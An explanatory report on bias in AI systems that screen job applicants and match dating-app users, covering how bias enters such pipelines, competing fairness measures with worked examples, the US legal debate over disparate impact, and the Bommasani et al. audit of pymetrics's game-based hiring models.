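# Bias and built-in preferences in AI systems that rank and match people

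## How AI systems rank and match people, and how bias enters

AI systems that rank and match people estimate who in a large pool suits a purpose, such as which applicants fit a job or which two users of a dating app might like each other. Some are classifiers, programs trained on past examples to sort cases into classes. Others use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and regulators audit both kinds for bias, which can mean disadvantaging a group of people or favouring something irrelevant to the task.

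The best recent figures on AI use in hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, a US professional body for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of their organisations, 27% used AI for recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Sixty percent of extra-large organisations used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Since large employers also attract the most applications, the share of applicants who encounter AI in recruiting is probably higher than 27%. According to a recap SHRM (2026) published in March, seven of the ten most common uses of AI in HR are in recruiting, including résumé screening and candidate matching.

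*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from an earlier publication, that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with "hiring algorithms". That term could include old keyword filters, which few HR managers would call AI, so the figure may not conflict with SHRM's. SHRM's figure is the safer one for AI in the current sense. The evidence on dating is journalistic. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) reports that many apps, faced with falling user numbers, are turning to AI for matchmaking.

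### One applicant in a hiring pipeline

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that leads from a pool of people to a decision. In *Key findings*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the typical case of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose one applicant is a graduate whose only work experience is in a shop.

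She first answers a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application. Software then extracts her education, jobs and skills from the résumé, and a model converts the text into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. The model learns in training to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, such as "ran the till" and "handled cash payments", even when they share no words.

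The system also creates an embedding for the job advertisement and compares it with the résumé's, usually by cosine similarity. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then retrieves the résumés closest to the advertisement. Many systems add a keyword search and some fixed business rules, as in the workflow of *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026). If the graduate's résumé is not retrieved, no later step will consider her.

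Retrieval is fast but fairly crude, so a slower model usually scores or re-orders the results. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a re-ranker in *ConFit v3*. An embedding model picks the 20 closest résumés for a job, and a language model then sorts them in small overlapping groups, from the bottom of the list up, so that a strong résumé can climb. One pass often left good candidates too low in the list, and a second pass fixed most of that. On data from a recruitment company, the best version raised the share of accepted résumés ranked in the top ten from about 62% to 69%.

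Another employer might ask the graduate to play a set of online games instead of submitting a résumé. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor whose games measure traits like appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1.

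An employer can also ask a language model directly for a judgment, and can choose what form the answer takes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six forms, including a yes-or-no decision, a numerical score, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of a whole list, on 210 résumés and four models. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

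The next step is to apply a cut-off score. At pymetrics the cut-off was 0.5, and on average 41.8% of applications fell below it. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look again at any that scored below the cut-off. The ICO similarly tells British applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a score below the threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can see the application.

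Human review is the last step, and in practice the weakest. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it covers regarded their tools as support for human decisions, but the evidence they supplied indicated that the tools were making the decisions alone. The regulator spoke to just over 30 employers, all volunteers according to its *Recruitment rewired*, so the finding cannot be used to estimate a national rate. But it would be a little surprising if the employers who declined to talk were more careful. Reviewers also do not reliably correct bias from earlier steps. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model shifted reviewers' decisions.

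### One user in a dating pipeline

A job applicant has already said yes by applying, so only the employer still has to choose. On a dating app, both people still have to accept, which engineers call reciprocal recommendation.

A new user of a dating app fills in his profile and sets limits such as age and distance. The app retrieves people who fall within those limits and whose own limits include him. For each possible pair, it then estimates how likely he is to accept her and how likely she is to accept him. Say he would accept Anna with probability 0.6 and she would accept him with probability 0.1. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. With Beth, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the chance is 12%. An app that sorts by the chance of a match will show him Beth first, although he would prefer Anna. He and Beth each swipe to accept or decline,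 and the app uses those swipes as training data for its next estimates.

So a user's results depend on what other people want as well as what he wants. If many users pass over people of his ethnicity, even an app that predicts their behaviour accurately will rank him lower on their lists and so reproduce their preference.

Some newer apps drop swiping. The *South China Morning Post* article describes a San Francisco woman who spent about 15 minutes on an app called Known, answering an AI voice's questions about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later the app proposed one man and explained in writing why they might suit each other. He was not her type and she did not want to pay US$15 to meet him, so they did not meet. When an app proposes only one person in several weeks, its choice matters far more than a profile's place in a long list.

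### Where bias enters

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case of a system that learned bias from past hiring. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for one job function and location, which scored applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

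Amazon's models tracked some 50,000 terms. Programming skills appeared on nearly every technical résumé, so they did little to distinguish applicants and received little weight. The models relied instead on style, favouring verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon neutralised the terms it had found but could not be sure that the models would not come to rely on others, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

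The story is limited as evidence because Dastin relied on anonymous sources and did not report the size of the gap or specify what the models treated as a successful résumé. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Hiring records can mislead a model even where no recruiter was prejudiced. In the two datasets that Yu and colleagues used, fewer than 0.05% of possible résumé-job pairs were labeled as accepted or rejected. Many of the cases that were hardest for their model included résumés that seemed stronger than the accepted one, probably from people who had never applied. A model trained on such records learns patterns in who applied as well as in who was qualified. If few women applied for a job in the past, the model can rank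 later female applicants lower. Swipe data has a similar flaw, because an app collects few swipes on people it rarely shows.

A language model can favour a group even if it has never seen an employer's files. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up the text's associations between names, groups and occupations. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment with human employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Pretraining text is a plausible cause of the model's gap, but Gao, Jiang and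 Yan did not trace the gap to any text.

After pretraining, developers use further examples and ratings to train a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive output. This post-training can shift the model for or against a group. Every model from 2024 or later in the same test showed either no significant racial gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overshot and has since moved back towards neutral. This remains a hypothesis, because they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the idea directly by comparing a model before and after post-training. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart differed by almost three points, so a model's size may matter as well as its date.

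Removing names and protected attributes (characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law limits unequal treatment) does not remove every source of bias, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for them. The word "executed" was a proxy at Amazon, and softball on a list of hobbies can hint at an applicant's sex. Proxies need not be recognisable to a human reader. The pymetrics classifiers used only data on how people played games, and Bommasani and colleagues still found racial differences in whom they recommended.

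Whoever sets up the system makes the last choices, including what text goes into the prompt, the instructions and material that a language model receives. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of that text by having six freely downloadable models play job-seekers of different races and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used coded-exclusion language, Black personas produced the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both women and men. The wording alone lowered ratings by 0.73 points, and the race label lowered them further. Real résumés seldom state a race, so the size of the effect may not carry over to screening. But the study does show that an employer can change a gap between groups by rewriting the advertisement, without changing the model.

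A cut-off can have the same effect without any change to the scores. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A cut-off that passes half of the higher-scoring group passes 42% of the other, or 84 people for every 100 from the higher-scoring group. If the cut-off rises until only 1% of the higher-scoring group passes, roughly as at the company with 10,000 applications for 100 places, about 0.58% of the other group passes, or 58 people for every 100.

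### Demographic bias, built-in preference, treatment and outcome

Most of these examples concern demographic bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats or affects people that correlates with a protected attribute. A model can also have a built-in preference, which is a systematic tendency that the task does not justify and that need not correlate with demographics. *Synapse* (2026) notes that scores from language models can reflect biases about education and prestige. Some models favour text they generated. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model picked, whoever the candidates were.

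Bias and built-in preferences can overlap. A system that favors famous universities has a built-in preference if the university has no bearing on the job. If one ethnic group attends those universities less often, the same preference also produces a demographic gap. An auditor who looks only at group totals will see the gap but miss its source, and one who checks only whether names affect the results will miss both.

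Auditors also have to separate unequal treatment of similar people from unequal outcomes between groups. Gao and colleagues tested treatment with pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the name. Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for real people, who differed in many ways. The pymetrics software gives the same score to the same gameplay regardless of who plays, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. Yet for about one in ten positions, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group, a statistically significant difference.

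A model can also pass men and women at equal rates while treating individual applicants unequally. This could happen if it added a little to every score that comes with a woman's name and took the same amount off for career breaks, which more women have. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in the four models they tested, but that result is only about treatment. They built the résumés themselves and kept qualifications fixed while changing the names, so the test could not show how real groups of applicants, with their different schools, careers and ways of writing, would fare.

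## Choosing what to measure: treatment, outcomes and exposure

An auditor has to decide what counts as bias before testing a system, because it can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. For example, ten equally qualified people apply for a job, five from group A and five from group B. The system ranks them A A A B A B B A B B, and the employer shortlists the top four, three of whom are from group A.

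### Changing only the protected attribute

The most direct test of unequal treatment is a paired test, the method Gao and colleagues used with names. If the system advances one version and rejects the other, the pair is discordant. The average effect is:

effect of the name = (discordant pairs favouring A − discordant pairs favouring B) ÷ all pairs

If only the application with the A name advances in 30 of 1,000 pairs, and only the one with the B name advances in 10, the effect is 2 percentage points. This is also the callback gap, the difference between the rates at which the two sets of applications advance. If the split were 20 and 20, the gap would be zero, even though the two applications received different decisions in 40 pairs.

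*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) proposes three measures for ranked lists. Intersection over union is the number of people who appear in the top k both before and after a change, divided by the number who appear in either. If changing the names replaces one person on a shortlist of four, three people are on both lists and five are on at least one, which gives 0.6. Absolute rank shift is the average number of places people move, although movements far down the list dominate it and have little practical effect. Rank-biserial correlation shows whether the changes consistently favour one group.

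Now suppose the system in the example never reads names but gives credit for rowing, which has nothing to do with the job, and the three people at the top all row. Swapping names would not change anyone's rank. The auditor would correctly conclude that names have no effect, but would miss the effect of rowing unless a further test varied that as well.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance. It is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, for A and 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, for B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so B's is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. US guidance commonly treats anything under 0.8 as a warning sign, provided the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues use the standard test for two proportions:

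z = (a − b) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) )

Here a and b are the two selection rates, m and n are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the example p is 0.4 and z is only 1.29. With 15 people in each group and the same selection rates, z would be 2.24. Bommasani and colleagues followed US guidance and analysed only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

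The z-test is a rough approximation for ten people, but one can count the possible shortlists exactly. If the employer chose four people at random, group A would get at least three of the places 26% of the time. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a limited pool without replacement. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) uses the same distribution to audit rankings. The whole order provides a little more evidence than the shortlist. The A ranks higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of an A with a B, and a random order would favour either group at least that strongly about one time in ten. The ranking is therefore suspicious, but a sample of ten is too small to prove much.

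The impact ratio also depends heavily on the cut-off. The same ranking would give a ratio of 0 with a shortlist of three and 0.75 with a shortlist of seven. Combining results for different jobs can hide a gap altogether. Bommasani and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The overall selection rates for men and women could still match.

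### Selection rates among the qualified

The impact ratio takes no account of who could do the job. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing only the people who could. Their condition, equal opportunity, is:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". Since all ten people in the example are qualified, the selection rates among the qualified are again 0.6 and 0.2, and the system falls well short of equal opportunity. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal selection rates among the unqualified.

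The result changes if the groups differ in qualifications. Suppose only the four people on the shortlist could do the job. The impact ratio would still be 0.33, but the system would have selected every qualified person in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity.

### Exposure and the top of the list

Selection rates treat fourth place as a full success and fifth as a complete failure. That is realistic if the employer interviews exactly four people. Many recruiters instead read down a list until they have seen enough, and then each place is worth a little less than the one above it. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, turned this into a measure of fairness. They borrowed a discount that search-engine researchers commonly use:

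exposure at a given rank = 1 ÷ log2(1 + rank)

First place has an exposure of 1, fourth place 0.43 and tenth place 0.29. A group's exposure is its members' average, which is 0.57 for A and 0.34 for B, a ratio of 0.60.

Singh and Joachims were concerned that a ranking can turn a tiny difference in merit into a large difference in opportunity. In their example, three men rank above three women because the men's estimated relevance to employers averages 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They say the women get 30% less exposure, which is roughly the gap in percentage points between the men's 64% share of total exposure and the women's 36%. Under their formula, the average woman gets 45% less exposure than the average man.

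Any single ranking has to put one person first, even when several are equally relevant, so Singh and Joachims let the system draw its ranking at random from several and average each person's exposure over the positions they might get. In their six-person example, equalising the two groups' exposure this way made the ranking only about 0.4% less useful to employers. But the constraint ignores relevance, and would produce the same alternating order of men and women even if almost all the women were unsuitable. Because of this, they also offer one version that makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance, and another that does this for each group's expected clicks.

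The discount is an assumption about how people read lists. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. Where possible, an auditor should measure how far down the list recruiters or app users look and use those figures instead.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2025) points out that averaging over the whole list can also be misleading when only the top matters. If nobody looks past the fourth person in the example, everyone below has zero exposure and the ratio between the groups falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Moving the remaining B candidates up to places five to eight would raise the whole-list ratio to 0.67 without getting any of them an interview.

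Skew@k is a simpler measure for shortlists. It divides a group's share of the top k by its share of the pool. Group B has 25% of the shortlist and 50% of the pool, so its Skew@k is 0.5, and group A's is 1.5. Some versions take the logarithm, so that zero means parity. Dividing 0.5 by 1.5 gives the impact ratio again, so for a single cut-off the two measures contain much the same information. Skew@k is convenient with several groups because it compares each group with the pool rather than with the best-performing group.

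*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) recommends Skew@k when only a place on the shortlist matters. If the ranking also influences later decisions, for instance when an employer combines it with interview scores, the paper recommends a version that gives higher places more weight. Moving the one shortlisted B candidate from fourth place to first would leave Skew@k at 0.5 but raise B's share of the exposure within the top four from 17% to 39%.

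### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Result in the example | Question it settles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | No effect | Does the name itself change the result? | Proxies such as rowing |
| Impact ratio | 0.33, not significant | Do the groups advance at different rates? | Qualifications and causes |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 0.6 and 0.2 | Do qualified people have the same chance in each group? | Errors in deciding who is qualified |
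| Average exposure | 0.57 and 0.34, ratio 0.60 | Do the groups get equal attention over the whole list? | Where the employer stops reading |
| Share of top four ÷ share of pool | 1.5 and 0.5 | Is a group under-represented on the shortlist? | Order within the shortlist |

These results are consistent. The name swap holds rowing constant, while the other measures include its effect. Exposure shows a smaller gap than the impact ratio because it gives some weight to everyone below the cut-off, and four of those six people are from group B.

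The choice of pass mark can also change the result with real applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had a language model rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than White applicants. When a 4 also counted, the pattern reversed, and with a pass mark of 3 the groups were nearly equal, although the estimates were imprecise. These comparisons of pass rates, called impact ratios, could not show whether the model was biased or the applicants differed. The researchers then changed the names and other race and gender cues in the same applications. Most of the eight models they tested rated women and minority candidates moderately higher, so the cues did influence the ratings. Yet removing names and pronouns barely changed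 the impact ratios, perhaps because the models could often infer race and gender from what remained.

An audit of a hiring system should include at least a paired test and an impact ratio, since neither can replace the other. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) combines three measures: the share of the top k that remains after a change to candidates' demographic details, the four-fifths ratio applied to that share, and selection rates among qualified candidates within the top k. Reporting several measures also makes it harder to pick the one with the best result afterwards.

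### Which measure should decide

Reporting every measure doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. People who favour equal treatment hold that applicants are entitled to be judged on the same terms, whatever that does to group totals. The US Justice Department took this side in June 2026 with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so penalising unequal outcomes pushes employers to decide by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a firefighters' promotion exam in New Haven. White candidates had done better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared liability.

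Equal treatment is inadequate as the only standard because a system can meet it by never reading names and still reward people for rowing. Ignoring group membership can even hurt the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example from criminal justice, where women are less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex overstates the women's risk, so some places, such as Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools. Such a tool would fail a paired test because it scores men and women with similar records differently, even though doing so makes it more accurate.

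Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a broader form of equal treatment, that people who are similar for the purposes of the task should get similar results:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for person x, D is the difference between two such sets, and d is how different the two people are for the task. Since the ten applicants are equally qualified, d is zero for every pair, so each must have the same 4 in 10 chance of a place. Only a lottery meets this requirement. A fixed shortlist of two As and two Bs does not, even though its impact ratio would be a perfect 1. Dwork and colleagues count justifying the choice of d among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil-rights group might propose it and that it should be public.

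Supporters of equal outcomes instead assume that the groups are equally capable and that gaps in the data mostly reflect disadvantage or bad measurement. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) traces much of the disagreement over measures to this choice between trusting the observed data and presuming equality. If the presumption is right, equal selection rates are a good check that doesn't rely on suspect records of merit. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could pass this check by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. If the groups do differ in the share of people who can do the job, requiring equal rates would also rule out a system that identified every capable person correctly.

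US law has traditionally taken a position between the two, and Burrows (2026) defends it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Until 2025, Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law. She replies to the Justice Department that the law forbids only unjustified gaps, and that whether a gap is justified depends on whether the screen measures what the job requires. She cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company could not show that the test was related to driving, and many of the women had done the work before.

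Both sides would allow a requirement that the job needs, but they differ on how much proof the employer must provide. The Justice Department presumes that requirements are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, so an employer might defend a preference for rowers by arguing that rowing shows teamwork. On Burrows's view, the employer would need evidence that rowers do the job better. The difference matters a great deal for AI screening, where a model can rely on thousands of features that nobody chose and that someone could probably rationalise afterwards. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC's own proposal to withdraw its guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw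 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show that when a system is not perfectly accurate, as real systems are not, its error rates can differ between groups even if it treats everyone by the same rule. It can therefore fail to give equal chances to the qualified, a standard that looks like a good compromise because a perfectly accurate system always satisfies it. Suppose a system correctly estimates each applicant's chance of doing well and selects everyone above 50%. In one group of 100, half have an 80% chance and half have 20%. In another group of 100, half have 60% and half have 40%. Each group contains 50 people who would do well, and the system selects 50 people from each. Those selected include 40 of the 50 who would do well in the first group, but only 30 of the 50 in the second.

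Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally keep the single cut-off and work on better estimates. Hardt and colleagues would hold the employer responsible for the difference, because the system misses good workers in the second group when its data about them is less informative, and the employer, unlike the applicants, can collect better data. Hardt and colleagues' argument is persuasive when better data is available at a reasonable price. When it isn't, equalising the rates means rejecting some people in favour of others with a lower estimated chance of doing well.

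### Who counts as qualified

In a real audit, the auditor has no list of qualified people and must judge who is qualified from imperfect evidence. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Past hiring decisions cover more people but include whatever bias the recruiters had. Performance ratings depend on managers, who can be biased too. Written criteria are clearer, but they may include requirements the job doesn't need, like Duke Power's high-school diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs* in 1971.

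Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias. Their example is that police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk that Black people will offend again. They suggest predicting outcomes less open to this distortion, such as arrests for violent crime. In hiring, the equivalent might be to predict sales figures or error counts instead of a manager's rating, for jobs that produce such numbers.

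Inaccurate labels can make a biased system look unbiased. Suppose all ten people in the example are qualified, but the employer's records list only the four shortlisted people as qualified, because past recruiters also favored rowers. The measured selection rate among the "qualified" is then 100% in both groups, just as it would be if the other six couldn't do the job. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that situations with different implications for fairness can produce identical statistics on groups, decisions and outcomes. To tell such situations apart, an auditor has to understand the job and how the records were made. The auditor can at least define "qualified" before seeing the results, and repeat the analysis with a second definition that relies on different people's judgment.

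## Measuring outcomes in deployed hiring systems

An employer or vendor that runs a hiring system usually keeps a record of every application, and an auditor with access to these records can measure what happened to real people. Each record should contain the position, the date, the score, the recommendation, and the applicant's race and sex. It should also contain an applicant number that stays the same across employers, so the auditor can see whether the same people keep failing.

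Outside researchers rarely get data from deployed hiring systems. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first of one vendor's decisions across several employers. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, screens people with online games and had scored every application. It supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information from the paper but gave it no veto over the findings.

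### How pymetrics scored applicants

pymetrics trained each model to pick out people who played its games like an employer's current staff, and the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which staff to use. Playing like the people already in a job is not quite the same as being able to do it well. If most of the chosen employees came from one group that tended to play in a particular way, gameplay could become a proxy for race.

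pymetrics tried to prevent this. In a study that it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid adverse impact, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in many positions. They don't know why, but one possible reason is that a model can be balanced on a vendor's test sample and unbalanced on the people who later apply.

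pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above the 0.5 cut-off, but some employers saw a more detailed result, such as red, yellow and green, or five tiers. These mostly subdivided the recommended applicants, so they don't affect the findings on rejection. But there could be a further gap in who reached the top tier, which the study did not examine.

### Pooled and per-position results

Among applicants who reported their race, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. In an earlier published analysis, researchers at pymetrics also pooled all applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got a quite different result when they analysed each position separately.

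| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Two invented positions show how both results can be true. For position X, the system recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.67 and z is about 2.8, so there is adverse impact against B. For position Y, it recommends 50 of 100 from A and 60 of 100 from B. Across both positions, it recommends 110 of 200 applicants from A (55%) and 100 of 200 from B (50%). The pooled ratio is 0.91, which does not reveal the adverse impact at X.

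The surplus at Y does not help someone from group B who applied to X. US guidelines also assess discrimination job by job, since they were written for a single employer. The per-position analysis is therefore the better test of a vendor's models, although pooling gives larger samples. The paper also reports an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which is easy to confuse with the pooled figure of 0.90. The aggregate ratio is an average of the ratios at each position, where Black applicants are compared with the group that did best there.

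Among hundreds of positions, some will show a significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the positions by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had equal chances. With 772 positions, the smallest p-value is compared with a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 772, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Every position up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to at most 5%. The correction lowered the share of positions with a significant gap from 17.6% to 10.6%. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common the problem is, but a regulator deciding which employers to investigate might reasonably start with the uncorrected one.

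The 82 positions that remained after correction attracted 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the equivalent shortfall was 29,320 applications.

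Before correction, 31% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 8% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rare. After correction, only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men, so an auditor who checked only sex would have found very little wrong with pymetrics.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor

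pymetrics let applicants play its games only once every 330 days and reused the results for later applications, so a poor performance could count against someone at other employers for most of a year. Also, 42 of its models served more than one company, although very few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant is rejected from every position they apply for. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

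To decide whether these rates were high, the researchers calculated what would happen if the positions made their decisions independently. The chance of failing everywhere would then be the product of the rejection rates:

P(rejected by all k positions) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If rejections were independent, pymetrics's average rejection rate of 41.8% would give a person roughly a 3% chance of being rejected from all of four positions, and a 0.02% chance for ten. The researchers instead calculated their baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions to which people applied. The observed rate of systemic rejection was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

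They then made the same comparison with data from a field experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of systemic rejection was close to what would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a distinctive result of screening by a single vendor.

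This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, so even employers using unrelated methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection. Following the same real people through employers that use different vendors would provide better evidence. Reusing one set of games does make some excess systemic rejection likely, but how much of it comes from the shared vendor is unknown.

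The models always give the same score to the same gameplay, so pymetrics could simulate how people would have done at positions they never tried, which gives a clearer picture of applicants' options. It ran a random sample through 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. The least successful person passed 52 models, or 11%.

Because people don't apply to 495 jobs, the researchers also restricted each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually assessed that person. This left an average of about 145 models per person, from which they drew smaller sets at random. People needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing only put them in the pool for a human recruiter, so getting an interview would probably take more applications.

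### Missing performance and missing race

The pymetrics data does not measure how well anyone later did the job. It shows that Black applicants passed less often in many positions, but not whether the models rejected people who would have performed as well as those they recommended. Bommasani and colleagues also could not check whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap in pass rates, which matters in US law. The data ends in 2022 and comes from games, so it is weak evidence about the language models that now read résumés.

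About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Some employers did not let pymetrics ask, and some applicants presumably declined to answer. The missing answers left some positions with too few people to analyse, and the researchers expect their results to understate total adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small. The data agreement mentions an exit screen for demographic questions, and people who thought they had played badly might have been less willing to fill it in.

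Bommasani and colleagues had no names, so they did not try to fill in the missing data. An auditor with names and addresses can estimate race in the United States with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor calculates the right-hand side for each racial group and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, and that 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 White people have a certain surname. An applicant with that name lives in an area that is 30% Black and 70% White. The products are 0.0006 and 0.0007, so the applicant has a 46% probability of being Black. When calculating selection rates, the auditor can count this person as 0.46 of a Black applicant and 0.54 of a White one.

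The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. For example, Vietnamese and Indian Americans both count as Asian, but they have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce the problem by adding voter lists, which show how common each surname is in each area. The census data also has flaws. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many of their less common names.

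*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns members of the networking site LinkedIn, cites evidence that the method works less well for younger people, possibly because the underlying census data is old. That is a serious drawback for an audit of graduate recruitment. The method also relies on US census tables, so it would have been useless for pymetrics's applicants in India and Britain.

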